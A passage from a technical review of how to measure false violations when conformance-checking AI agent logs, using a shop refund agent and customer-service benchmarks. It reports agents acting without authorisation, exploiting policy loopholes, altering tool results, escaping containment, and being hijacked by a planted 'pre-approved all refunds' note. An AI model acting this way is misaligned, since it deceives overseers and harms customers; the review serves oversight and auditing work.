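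The shop probably raised the cost of a missing identity check because it cares about those checks, but the checker minimises total cost, so it will now report a missing check only when it can't find a lower-cost explanation. Costs that reflect how serious a deviation is may therefore be unsuitable for working out what happened. *History-based construction of log-process alignments for conformance checking* similarly argues that analysts often set costs by judgement and get alignments that aren't the most probable explanation. It proposes deriving the costs from past runs instead. That should help with diagnosis, but past runs show only what usually happens, which may include breaches.

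Alignments can also be slow to compute. In *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) prove that computing them is PSPACE-complete for safe and sound workflow nets, the standard class of models in process mining. (A net is safe if no place ever holds more than one token, and sound if every run can finish properly and every step is possible in some run.) PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either. They also show that polynomial time is enough for nets like the refund sequence, where each step has one place before it and one after it, and the net contains a single token. The hard cases are mostly workflows with parallel branches, particularly if the same activity appears in several places.

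Rehse and colleagues call alignments the current state of the art. Alignments are the best choice when someone has to read individual flagged runs and see where each left the prescribed path. Unlike token replay with unknown events removed, an alignment would also show the call that exports customer records, as a log move.

### Declarative constraints

Both methods above compare the run with the whole sequence, including the parts that serve no requirement. Declarative constraints make it possible to test the requirements themselves.

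Constraints in Declare have an exact meaning in linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. Ordinary linear temporal logic describes sequences that never end. An agent's run does end, and some rules can be decided only then. For example, the rule that a notification must follow every refund is

$$G(\text{refund} \rightarrow F\,\text{notification})$$

where $G$ again means "at every point in the trace" and $F$ means "at this point or some later one". Alternate precedence, the stricter template for confirmations, is

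$$G(\text{refund} \rightarrow Y(\neg\text{refund}\; S\; \text{confirmation}))$$

where $Y$ means "at the previous event" and $S$ means "since". In words: whenever a refund occurs, a confirmation has already occurred, and no other refund has occurred since that confirmation.

Software can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads events. The automaton for "identity check before refund" needs three states: unverified, verified and violated. It starts in unverified. An identity check moves it to verified, where it stays for the rest of the run. If a refund arrives while it is in unverified, it moves to violated and stays there. Other events don't change the state. A trace satisfies the constraint if the automaton ends in verified or unverified, so a run with no refund passes even without an identity check.

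In the example, the identity automaton reaches its verified state at the first event, and the equivalent automata for eligibility and confirmation reach theirs at the third and fourth. The refund comes fifth, so all three constraints hold. The flag from the fixed sequence is therefore a false violation, as long as these constraints express everything the shop requires.

Another shop's policy could reverse this result. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a retail policy from tau-bench that requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. Under that policy, the run in the example is correct and the six-step sequence breaks the rules, because the agent opens the order before confirming who the user is.

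Their version of the rule also requires more than simple precedence. Before the agent can read an order's details, it must have successfully looked up the user's account by email, and the order must belong to that account. A constraint on activity names alone would accept a failed identity check, or a successful check of the wrong person. This would cause missed breaches rather than false violations, but a shop that relies on constraints to clear flagged runs needs to avoid both.

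A constraint checker reports which rule failed and at which event. It can also give a score. In the method that Rehse and colleagues describe, the score for a trace relates the number of violations to the number of rules. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and calculate

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

The benchmark's rules come from one correct run of each task, so rules about the order of calls make up a large part of the weight. This is fair in the benchmark, where each task fixes the procedure. If the shop generated its rules from one correct refund, it would mostly recreate the six-step sequence and its false violations.

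Constraints are the natural choice for measuring false violations when the requirements are conditions on particular steps. But they don't show what a permitted run would have looked like, so an alignment may still help explain a flag to the people who run the process.

### Why fitness is not a false-violation rate

A fitness of 0.98 does not mean that 2% of runs were wrong or that 2% of flags were false, as four runs of the refund agent show.

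| Run | Fitness by token replay | Fitness by alignment | Three required constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the six-step sequence | 1 | 1 | all hold |
| Checks identity before the order lookup | 0.857 | 0.833 | all hold |
| Checks identity only after the refund | 0.857 | 0.833 | identity rule violated |
| Never checks identity | 0.833 | 0.909 | identity rule violated |

A harmless change in the order of steps gets the same two scores as a refund to an unverified customer. The agent that never checks identity gets a better alignment score than the one that checks it too early, because a missing step counts as one move and a misplaced step counts as two. The scores measure distance from the workflow model, and that distance has little to do with whether the agent broke a requirement.

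Fitness for a whole log also averages over steps rather than counting runs. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund runs, the sequence flagged 95 of 950 legitimate runs and 40 of 50 breaches. If the 95 runs all checked identity before the lookup and the 40 never checked it, the total alignment cost is $95 \times 2 + 40 \times 1 = 230$, the worst-case cost is 11,960, and fitness is about 0.981, while the false-violation rate is 10%. If the 95 runs had instead checked identity after the refund, fitness would be the same, but the false-violation rate would be zero because every flag would be correct.

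The same gap appears in an example from van der Aalst and colleagues, who compared a log of 1,391 reimbursement cases with a model that allows only the most common sequence of steps. Only 455 cases (33%) fitted the model completely, but fitness was 0.8 because the other cases shared many steps with that sequence.

Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Mining*, applied conformance checking to 371 runs of a simulated coffee shop in which four AI agents handled orders, stock, drinks and refunds. Eighteen practitioners then explored the results and rated their usefulness. The study supports using process-mining tools on agent logs. It doesn't give a false-violation rate, and one calculated from these runs wouldn't represent normal operation because the researchers deliberately induced some of the failures.

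### Precision and generalisation

A rule set that allows everything has a fitness of 1. It never raises a flag, so its false-violation rate is 0%, but it also misses every breach. Rozinat and van der Aalst illustrate this with a Petri net that accepts its activities in any order. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) adds a second measure because fitness alone is uninformative for a permissive model.

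The second measure is precision. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (2019) defines it by how much behaviour the model allows that never occurred in the log. A model generalises well if it allows behaviour that hasn't occurred yet but probably will. A rule set that allows everything therefore generalises perfectly but has very poor precision. Precision and generalisation are both properties of a model in relation to a log, so precision can't be calculated for a single flag.

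In the reimbursement example, the 1,391 cases followed 21 different sequences. A model that lists all 21 has perfect fitness and good precision, but it generalises badly because it would flag any new sequence. A permissive model has perfect fitness and generalises well, but it allows nonsensical sequences, such as five decisions in a row with no examination. Van der Aalst and colleagues' preferred model lets the examination and the ticket check happen in either order, requires both before a decision, and does well on all these measures.

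A workflow model that generalises poorly can cause false violations when an agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the refund agent has used only two of the twelve sensible orderings so far. A workflow model that lists only those two would produce no false violations in the current log. After an update to the language model, the agent might start using a third sensible ordering, and the rule would flag every run that used it.

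High precision isn't always desirable. The refund agent's three precedence constraints have low precision when measured against a log with only two orderings, because they allow many others. Most of the sensible orderings are missing from the log only because the agent hasn't happened to use them, so the shop would gain nothing by forbidding them. The shop needs to know how many breaches the rules let through, which process-mining precision doesn't measure. Reports of a false-violation rate should therefore include the share of known breaches that the same rules flagged.

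### Splitting a workflow into constraints

An organisation that has a complete workflow model but no separate list of requirements can still find out which part of the model is producing the flags, by converting the model into separate constraints. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, convert a workflow net into Declare constraints, one for each place. The constraint for the first place requires that the opening step occur at most once, and the one for the last place requires that the run end with a closing step. Each place in between gives an alternate precedence constraint, which means that every step after the place must be preceded by a new occurrence of a step before it. Barbaro and colleagues prove that, for a safe and sound net, the constraints together allow exactly the same runs as the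 net.

The refund sequence has seven places, so it produces seven constraints.

| Constraint | Identity check before the lookup | Identity check after the refund |
|---|---|---|
| At most one order lookup | holds | holds |
| Lookup before identity check | violated | holds |
| Identity check before eligibility check | holds | violated |
| Eligibility check before confirmation | holds | holds |
| Confirmation before refund | holds | holds |
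| Refund before notification | holds | holds |
| Run ends with notification | holds | holds |

Token replay and alignments gave these two runs identical scores, but the runs violate different constraints. The harmless run violates only "lookup before identity check", which isn't necessary to meet any of the shop's requirements. If that constraint causes most of the flags, the shop knows which part of the workflow to examine.

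However, the split doesn't show whether a flag is false. If the agent swapped the identity and eligibility checks but did both before the refund, it would violate the same constraint as the run that paid an unverified customer. The derived constraints describe neighbouring steps, but the requirement concerns the identity check and the refund, three steps apart.

Barbaro and colleagues tried the method on a public log of building permit applications in a Dutch municipality, with 975 traces after preparation. They produced the model with the α-algorithm, an early method for deriving a Petri net from a log, and then converted the net into 129 constraints. Of these, 77 were each violated by at least one trace.

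Barbaro and colleagues examined one constraint that held in 99.7% of traces. It required a permit decision to be created or a coordination step to occur before anyone set the decision status. In the three traces that violated it, an earlier event recorded that the applicant needed no permit or only had to notify the municipality. The researchers think these cases bypassed the usual decision because there was no permit to decide on. If so, the cases are probably legitimate exceptions that the model left out.

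Many of the constraints that failed most often concerned the end of the process. Applications in the log finish in many ways, and the α-algorithm does not account for how often each event occurs, so it built all of these endings into the net. Barbaro and colleagues attributed the resulting violations to systematic defects in the model rather than unusual behaviour by staff.

The figure of 77 out of 129 counts constraints rather than runs, and it includes any constraint that fails in even one of the 975 traces. The α-algorithm derived the model from the same log, so nobody had prescribed it to the municipality's staff. The algorithm also does not guarantee a sound net, which the proof of equivalence requires. Barbaro and colleagues present the test as a demonstration and leave a proper evaluation to later work. Still, the test suggests that a review could sensibly begin by sorting the constraints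 by how often they fail. A reviewer would read the runs if a constraint fails in three of them, and check the rule first if it fails in most, although agents can also commit the same breach repeatedly.

### Checking during a run

All of these methods work on finished runs. Some also work while the agent is still acting, but an unfinished trace needs different treatment. Suppose the agent has looked up the order and verified identity, as the workflow prescribes. An ordinary alignment with the complete sequence would show four missing steps and a fitness of 0.5, although the agent hasn't reached those steps yet.

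*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses four verdicts for LTLf rules on unfinished traces. A rule is permanently satisfied or permanently violated when no later events can change the result. It is temporarily satisfied or temporarily violated when the result would stand if the run stopped now, but later events could still reverse it. The verdicts on two rules change as follows during the example run.

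| Latest event | Identity check before refund | Notification after refund |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| Identity check | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| Lookup, eligibility check, confirmation | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| Refund | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated |
| Notification | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied |

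The verdict on the notification rule stays temporary until the run ends, because the agent could always issue another refund. A checker that treated temporary violations as final would flag every refund at the moment of payment. The same mistake can occur in a later review of the log. If someone exports the log at noon, some runs will still be in progress, and a checker that treats them as finished will flag any refund whose notification goes out a minute later. An analyst should leave out unfinished runs or give them the four-valued verdict.

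Recent systems for AI agents apply this distinction. Elkoussy and Perez test each proposed call before it runs, stop it only if it would definitely violate a rule, and leave rules about later steps until the end. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use one set of rules both to block calls during a run and to grade recorded runs. In their refund example, the agent needs approval before issuing a refund and can refund at most $42, so the system rejects a $50 refund before any money moves. If a required confirmation is still missing after a refund, the system treats it as pending. At the end of the session, the system reminds the agent of anything pending and reports a violation only if the agent still doesn't act.

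Xiao and colleagues prove that checking during a run and checking after it give the same verdict on the same complete trace, for rules whose violations always become definite at some point in the run. The refund agent's precedence rules are such rules. But a check that blocks calls also changes the trace. Under the fixed sequence, the violation in the example is permanent from the first event, the identity check, because no later step can put the lookup first. A blocking checker would stop that call, and the agent would probably then look up the order, verify identity and continue, leaving a trace that matches the workflow. Xiao and colleagues' system removes rejected calls from the trace it monitors, so a study of false violations would have to count the rejections separately.

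Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, intervenes earlier, while the language model is writing the call. It passes each proposed call and the history so far to a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together. If the call would violate a rule, the model writes another one. On tau-bench tasks, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, since the system doesn't let a non-compliant call through. The completion figures are more informative and suggest that enforcement didn't obstruct much useful work, but they don't rule out false violations. A completed task counts only if the agent complied with the policy, so the gain from making non-compliant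 successes compliant could outweigh the loss of some legitimate tasks that the rules obstructed.

A check during the run can prevent harm only if the rule fires in time. In the replayed attacks on GPT-4o, Kekatos and colleagues found that a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. When a rule fired before the final call, the median lead was one tool call.

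The system's response to a violation also matters. The milder check that Elkoussy and Perez tried, which allows a blocked call if the agent repeats it, improved compliance for five of seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst setting for four of the seven because the agents had no chance to recover.

Rules can also specify what should happen after a violation. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues describe compensation constraints, which take effect only once another rule is permanently violated. For example, the shop could require a supervisor's review after any refund issued before the identity check. The checker would still record the original violation, but it could distinguish runs in which the review took place from runs in which it did not.

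## Finding the cause of each deviation

A conformance checker can show where the refund agent left the prescribed path, but not why. The log might be wrong, the rule might be too strict, the case might be unusual, or the agent might have done something it shouldn't have. Only some of these deviations break a requirement, so someone has to investigate them before counting false violations. The cause also determines the fix, since rewriting a rule won't help if the log is missing a timestamp.

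### A procedure from process mining

*A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) sets out five steps for assessing a deviation in a business process. The analyst stops at the first step that completes the assessment.

| Step | What the analyst considers | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log error | Whether the data show what really happened | False alarm (log) |
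| 2. Model error | Whether the workflow model is correct and suits this process | False alarm (model) |
| 3. Exception | The type of case, and conditions outside the organisation's control | Exception |
| 4. Impact | Compliance, outcome, performance and standardisation | Neutral deviation |
| 5. Possible reaction | Whether a reaction would achieve more than it costs | Positive, negative or "reaction-inefficient" deviation |

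A log that shows a logout without an earlier login must be wrong, because that sequence is impossible. An outdated diagram is a model error. A tax payment without a purchase order is an exception to a rule meant for ordinary invoices. If a deviation is not a log error, a model error or an exception, the analyst assesses it together with similar ones, because a single case can mislead by chance. In one worked example, a company skips the step "receive payment". This saves time but breaks internal rules and defeats the purpose of the process, so the deviation is negative. It is worth preventing because the company's software could enforce the step.

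Grohs and colleagues collected 23 factors and 63 overlapping categories from 32 papers. They interviewed six practitioners, who thought aloud about four deviations in an invented procurement process, and used the answers to shorten the list and put it in order. A focus group of three researchers helped them refine it to eleven factors and seven results. They dropped intent along the way, because an employee who means well may not foresee the consequences.

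Eight other practitioners, with an average of 14.6 years' experience, then tried the procedure on deviations in fictional companies. None of them found a missing factor or category, and they mostly reached similar assessments. Grohs and colleagues did not measure whether the classifications were correct, because the descriptions were too open to interpretation for the answers to be compared. The test suggests that the steps come in a sensible order, but it does not provide an error rate.

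The procedure needs two changes before it can help to measure false violations. Grohs and colleagues advise analysts to filter out log errors, model errors and exceptions, because these need no response from the business. A study of false violations has to keep them, because they will make up most of the false violations. In the fourth step, analysts also weigh compliance against time, cost and quality, so a deviation could be rated positive even though it breaks a requirement. For example, a refund agent that skips identity checks might please customers and save money. Reviewers should decide whether a run contains a breach before anyone weighs the benefits.

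### Outcomes for agents

The procedure by Grohs and colleagues can rule out the log, the model and an exception as the cause of a deviation, but it doesn't then identify who was responsible. This matters for AI agents because the user, the agent and the surrounding software can each cause a deviation, and each needs a different response. Adding these three causes could give the procedure six outcomes, though nobody seems to have tested such an extension.

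| Outcome | Refund agent example | Is it a breach? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log error | A supervisor approves a refund by phone and records it late | Depends on what really happened | Records that the agent can't edit, such as the bank's |
| Specification error | The rule demands an order lookup before the identity check | No, if the requirement was met | The requirement's text, the rule owner's answer, and what competent staff do |
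| Justified exception | The email system is down, so the customer gets a letter instead | No | The rule owner's answer about this type of case |
| User error | An employee wrongly tells the agent that the customer has passed the identity check | Yes, if it breaks a requirement | The user's words, compared with the facts and the user's authority |
| Agent misbehaviour | The agent pays without asking the customer | Yes, if it breaks a requirement | The user's words, reruns, and other agents that comply |
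| Change in the environment | An update to the lookup tool makes the old order of steps impossible | Depends on what the agent did next | The date the deviations began, and a rerun with the old tool |

A user error is a wrong or unauthorised request that the agent carries out faithfully. If the request breaks a requirement, the run is a breach rather than a false violation. But if a customer asks for a refund on the wrong order, confirms it and later regrets it, all three of the shop's requirements hold, so a flag on that run would be false.

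Agent misbehaviour covers several different problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared system as a test copy.
- **Excess initiative.** The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.
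- **Hijacking.** Instructions that someone planted in a file, web page or tool result redirect the agent.
- **Pursuit of its own goal.** Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, mention a later incident that is harder to explain as a mistake, in which OpenAI agents escaped containment and mounted a coordinated attack on the platform Hugging Face.

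That incident also affects the check for log errors. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation in which the evaluation group METR found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. If an agent's log disagrees with the bank's, the agent may have caused the error.

Changes in the environment can look like agent misbehaviour. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted a customer-service benchmark for Japanese and compared it with a machine-translated version. A language model used to judge the causes of failure attributed 54 of GLM-5.2's 86 failures on the translated retail tasks to the test software. The main reason was that the tool descriptions were in Japanese while the tools still expected English input. A deployed agent would have the same trouble if an update changed a tool but not its description.

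### The requirement's text and the rule owner

The quickest way to test for a specification error is to read the requirement behind the rule, which is enough to settle a case like the early identity check. If the requirement is unclear, the reviewer has to ask the person responsible for the rule what it is for.

The text of a policy may not be enough to find the cause of a deviation, as a well-known case from the airline tests in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to tau-bench, shows. Under the airline's policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but any reservation, including basic economy, can change cabin. Claude Opus 4.5 had to help a distressed customer who wanted to change a basic economy flight. It upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for other classes. The benchmark scored the run as a failure because the expected response was a refusal.

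Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution legitimate, but Anthropic's system card for the model, a longer report on its testing, calls it a loophole that conflicts with the apparent intent of the policy. The system card also describes another loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one instead of modifying the original.

If the requirement is the policy as written, the upgrade doesn't breach it and the failing score is a false violation. But the airline may have wanted to stop people with cheap tickets from changing their plans at all. If so, the run is a breach, and the policy also contains a specification error because it doesn't state that rule. The airline could equally be happy to sell the upgrade. Only the rule owner could settle this, and there isn't one because the airline is fictional.

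Anthropic also tried a more explicit policy, which stated that the aim was to prevent any path to modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the original wording caused the behaviour and that the model wasn't determined to help regardless of the policy. The result doesn't show which reading of the original policy was right.

The handling of loopholes was one of several faults in the airline tasks. After Anthropic corrected them, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%. Many of the apparent failures were therefore caused by faults in the test, although the published scores don't show how many involved loopholes.

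### The user's words

To distinguish a user error from agent misbehaviour, a reviewer mainly needs to know what the user asked for. Anthropic's classifier, which can approve Claude Code's actions in place of a person, by default treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction, and a request to "clean up old branches" of a code repository doesn't authorise deleting the shared copies. An agent that deletes them after such a vague request shows excess initiative.

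This default can be hard to apply. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. Human reviewers could easily make the same mistake.

The reviewer must also be sure that the instruction came from the user. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so an unauthorised task can look authorised. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that people may blame a user's instruction when untrusted data from a tool determined what the agent did. Without the tool results, a reviewer will struggle to tell a hijacked agent from one that followed a bad request.

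There don't seem to be published figures on how often real users cause deviations, but researchers have measured the errors of simulated users. In *τ²-Bench*, a language model plays the customer and follows written instructions. Two annotators checked each conversation for departures from those instructions, unnatural replies and misuse of the customer's tools.

| Type of task | Conversations | With a user error | With an error that prevented success |
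|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The telecom rate is probably lower because the simulated customer has a fixed set of phone controls, which leaves less room to improvise. These figures can't be used to estimate how often real customers make improper requests, since most of the errors are departures from a script. But they show that it is unsafe to assume the agent caused every failed run. In the retail part of J-tau, Yano and colleagues' judge attributed 36 of GLM-5.2's 63 failures to the simulated user, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test.

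### Reruns

A reviewer can change one thing, run the case again in a test environment, and see whether the deviation disappears. For example, the reviewer can remove a suspicious sentence from a web page to test for hijacking, or restore last month's version of a tool to test for a change in the environment.

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) used reruns in *AgentGuardian* to check whether the rules or the model had caused a flag. Their system observes an agent handling ordinary requests, learns which tool sequences, inputs and processing times are normal, and flags anything else. They tried it on a research assistant and an IT support agent, both running on GPT-4.1. Each agent handled 60 requests for learning and another 40 benign requests for testing.

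The rules wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 benign test runs (10%). In another 6 (7.5%), the system flagged the run because the model responded to a legitimate request by inventing a file name or proposing an irrelevant tool. Abaev and colleagues attribute these 6 failures to the model, and they reran the cases to confirm this. When they switched both agents to the weaker GPT-4o mini, such failures rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for IT support, which fits their diagnosis.

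Counting every flag on a benign request as a false rejection would raise the false-rejection rate from 10% to 17.5%. Half of the false rejections involved very long inputs or processing times up to ten times longer than expected, and Abaev and colleagues concede that these could arguably count as model failures. Reclassifying them would lower the false-rejection rate to 5% and raise the model-failure rate to 12.5%. The remaining false rejections departed from the workflows the system had learned, which Abaev and colleagues attribute to too few examples.

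A model can cause a failure without committing a breach. For example, an agent that tries to open a file that doesn't exist has made a mistake, but it may not have broken any requirement, in which case the flag is still a false violation. This is another reason to record the cause of a deviation separately from whether it was a breach.

One rerun is rarely enough, because agents vary from run to run. If an agent skips the confirmation in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that it will include the confirmation in a single rerun even if nothing has changed. The chance that it will do so in ten reruns in a row is only about 3%.

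### Staff, other agents and reference solutions

If competent staff and several different agents all depart from a rule at the same step, the rule may well be the cause. The staff may have found that the step serves no purpose, and the agents may have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. But agents can also deviate in the same way because they share a model, a prompt, a faulty tool or a document with planted instructions.

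Hua and colleagues provide an example of different agents making the same mistake. They used the majority vote of three language models to label runs from τ³-bench, a later version of the same customer-service benchmark. The labels show at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Many of these violations were changes to the database without the user's approval of the exact change. Customers still need to approve changes to their orders, even though two models from different developers broke the policy in most of their runs.

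Both are fairly small models, so their agreement is weak evidence about the policy. Shared deviation is better evidence when the agents follow the other rules well, run on different models, and deviate only at one step. Even then, the rule owner should have a chance to explain what the step prevents. Staff are a useful comparison because they don't share a model's training, but they can share bad habits, such as redating an invoice at MonCorp, which was illegal no matter how many colleagues did it.

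When a run comes from a benchmark, reviewers can also compare it with the reference solution, which records what the designers considered a correct run. A difference is a reason to read the run, but it doesn't establish a breach, because the reference solution may itself break the policy or depend on a choice the instructions leave open. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the original τ-bench airline tasks that keeps only 26 of the 50. Some of the omitted tasks have answer keys that contradict the policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy says the agent must not cancel. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks in the revised benchmark were still invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which to use, so an agent could match the reference solution only by luck.

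### Twenty-two false alarms

Hua and colleagues also explain in unusual detail why rules flagged legitimate runs. They propose a form of insurance in which an agent's provider deposits money to back promises, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list. If a user reports a violation, a program checks the recorded trace, and the user gets a payment if the agent broke the promise.

They tested the programs on runs from AgentDojo, τ³-bench and ClawsBench, which simulates office work. The programs flagged 22 of the 298 runs that had no labelled violation (7.4%). Sixteen of the 22 came from AgentDojo, five from ClawsBench and one from τ³-bench.

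In 15 of the 22 runs, the user had given permission only in free text. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request. The program flagged the email because the address wasn't in the structured list it used to check recipients. These flags fall between a log error and a specification error, since the permission was in the trace but not in a form that the rule could use. Hua and colleagues recommend that agents record such permissions as structured data, because a program can't reliably interpret a sentence.

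The other seven runs involved ambiguous policies. An airline customer moved five reservations from business class to economy, which includes fewer free bags. The policy doesn't specify whether the customer must then pay for bags already on a booking. The promise treated those bags as chargeable, but the labellers saw no violation, and the benchmark's reference solution changed only the cabin. In an AgentDojo run, the agent posted to one page of a website that the user had named, and it was unclear whether the permission covered the whole site.

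The five ClawsBench flags look more like specification errors. One policy rule requires the agent to change strategy after more than three identical requests, to avoid getting stuck in a loop. The promise counted every identical request, so it flagged an agent that reread a document several times while editing it, along with two similar runs. Another rule requires the agent to read content before sharing it outside the company. The flagged agent shared a file without opening it, but the user had chosen both the file and the recipient. In the fifth run, the agent checked two chat channels before archiving them, but the promise counted only one type of request as a check, and the agent had used a different one.

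Better recording did not reduce the number of false alarms. When Hua and colleagues added more structured records to τ³-bench and ClawsBench, the share of runs with a violation that were detected across all three benchmarks rose from 63.6% to 79.8%, but false alarms also rose, from 20 to 22. The new records added calls to check against the ClawsBench promises, which were still too literal. Most of the false alarms came from AgentDojo, whose records did not change.

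Three of the 22 false alarms may not be entirely false, which leaves 19 undisputed. In two of the 15 free-text runs, the program also flagged a real mistake. One agent sent money to the placeholder account "UNKNOWN_IBAN", and another sent an invitation to an address it had made up. Human reviewers also counted one of the three flags for repeated requests as a real violation.

### When reviewers disagree

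The figures from ClawsBench show how misleading a simple measure of agreement can be. Two people labelled a sample of 30 runs separately, agreed on 27, and settled the other three by discussion. The majority vote of the language models matched their final labels on 24 of the 30 runs, but identified only one of the five violations the people had found. Labelling every run as clean would have matched on 25. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.14 between the majority vote and the final labels.

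Reviewers can also agree that a run went wrong but choose different causes, because they define "cause" differently. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test of methods for tracing agent failures, describes three definitions in use: the earliest decisive error, the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and the first visible sign of trouble. Suppose the refund agent misreads the purchase date during the eligibility check, pays the customer, and then quotes the wrong date in the notification. The cause is the eligibility check under the first definition, the refund under the second, and the notification under the third. The first definition is usually the most useful for repairing rules.

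It therefore helps to have two people classify each flag independently. Each should record whether a requirement was breached, which one, and what caused the breach, with evidence for each answer. If they still disagree after discussion, the rule owner can decide what the requirement means, but not what happened in the run. Flags that nobody can resolve should go in their own category, because counting them all as "false" or all as "correct" would hide the uncertainty. The estimated rate has to account for both that uncertainty and reviewer error.

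### Runs with two causes

Long runs often contain several mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding critical errors, includes a case study of an airline agent that made nine separate errors. Only one directly caused the task to fail. The agent committed to upgrading only the outbound flight, although the policy requires the same cabin for the whole reservation. Earlier, the agent had falsely told the customer that travel insurance waives change fees. This did not affect the final result, but it probably also breached the airline's policy, which tells agents not to give information that didn't come from the user or the tools. A review of flags would therefore have to include this error, even though a review of task failures could ignore it.

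Each flag should get its own verdict, because a run that contains a real violation can also contain a false flag. A per-run rate misses that false flag, since any breach makes the whole run illegitimate and so excludes it from the count of false violations. In 44 of 49 τ³-bench runs where Hua and colleagues' programs correctly detected a violation, the rule that fired matched one the labellers had identified. In the other five, the run contained a violation, but the flag itself may have been false.

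Reruns are harder to interpret when a deviation has two causes. *SIRCA* (2026), another method for tracing failures, notes that changing a step and watching the final outcome often doesn't distinguish the original error from later steps that passed it on. If either cause alone would produce the deviation, removing just one won't prevent it. A reviewer who suspects both a vague policy and a planted instruction should test the agent without each, and then without both.

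### Three refund runs

Suppose the shop's fixed six-step sequence flags the following three runs. The shop requires only that the identity check, the eligibility check and the customer's confirmation come before the refund.

In the first run, the agent verifies identity before looking up the order and does everything else in sequence. The payment records agree with the log, so a log error is unlikely. The reviewer finds that every run since 3 March has the same deviation, and that an update that day made the lookup tool require a verified customer number. With the old tool, the agent returns to the prescribed order. The cause is a change in the environment, which left the rule outdated. All three requirements are met, so the flag is a false violation, and it will recur in every run until the shop changes the rule.

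The trace of the second run contains no identity check. A shop employee had told the agent, "I've checked her ID, please refund order 5512," and the shop allows agents to rely on such statements from staff. The trace can't show whether the statement was true. If the shop's records confirm the check, an event is missing from the agent's log and the flag is a false violation. If the employee never did the check, the deviation is a user error and a breach, although the agent behaved the same way in both cases.

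In the third run, a customer asks whether she can return a coat. The agent looks up the order and also gets back a delivery note saying "customer has pre-approved all refunds". It verifies her identity, finds the coat eligible and pays the refund without asking her to confirm. Her question didn't authorise a refund, so this could be excess initiative, or the agent may have relied on the note. The reviewer runs the case ten times with the note and ten times without it. The agent skips the confirmation nine times with the note and once without. If an outsider wrote the sentence to influence the agent, the cause is hijacking. If a warehouse worker put it on the wrong order by accident, the agent made an honest mistake in trusting it. The flag is correct in both cases because the customer never confirmed the refund.

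## Estimating the rate from a reviewed sample

Reviewing every run in a large log is rarely practical, so reviewers usually have to estimate the false-violation rate from a sample that includes both flagged and unflagged runs.

Suppose the refund agent completes 10,000 runs in a month and the workflow rule flags 1,200 of them. These figures and all the refund figures below are invented.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged runs separately

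A random sample of 500 runs from this log would contain only about 60 flagged runs. If the rule flagged 1% of runs, it would contain about five. Stratified sampling, which draws separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged runs, is more efficient. For the same effort, the shop could review 200 flagged runs and 300 unflagged ones.

Every run in a group should have the same chance of selection. If the shop reviewed only the flags that customers complained about, it would probably overestimate the share of flags that are false. The shop also can't substitute unflagged legitimate runs for false violations because, as *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out, the safe runs that a monitor accepts may differ from those it rejects.

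Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues used this design on agent runs in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). They built AI scanners that flag runs affected by a fault in the benchmark, such as a broken tool or a leaked answer. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people review 25 runs that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not.

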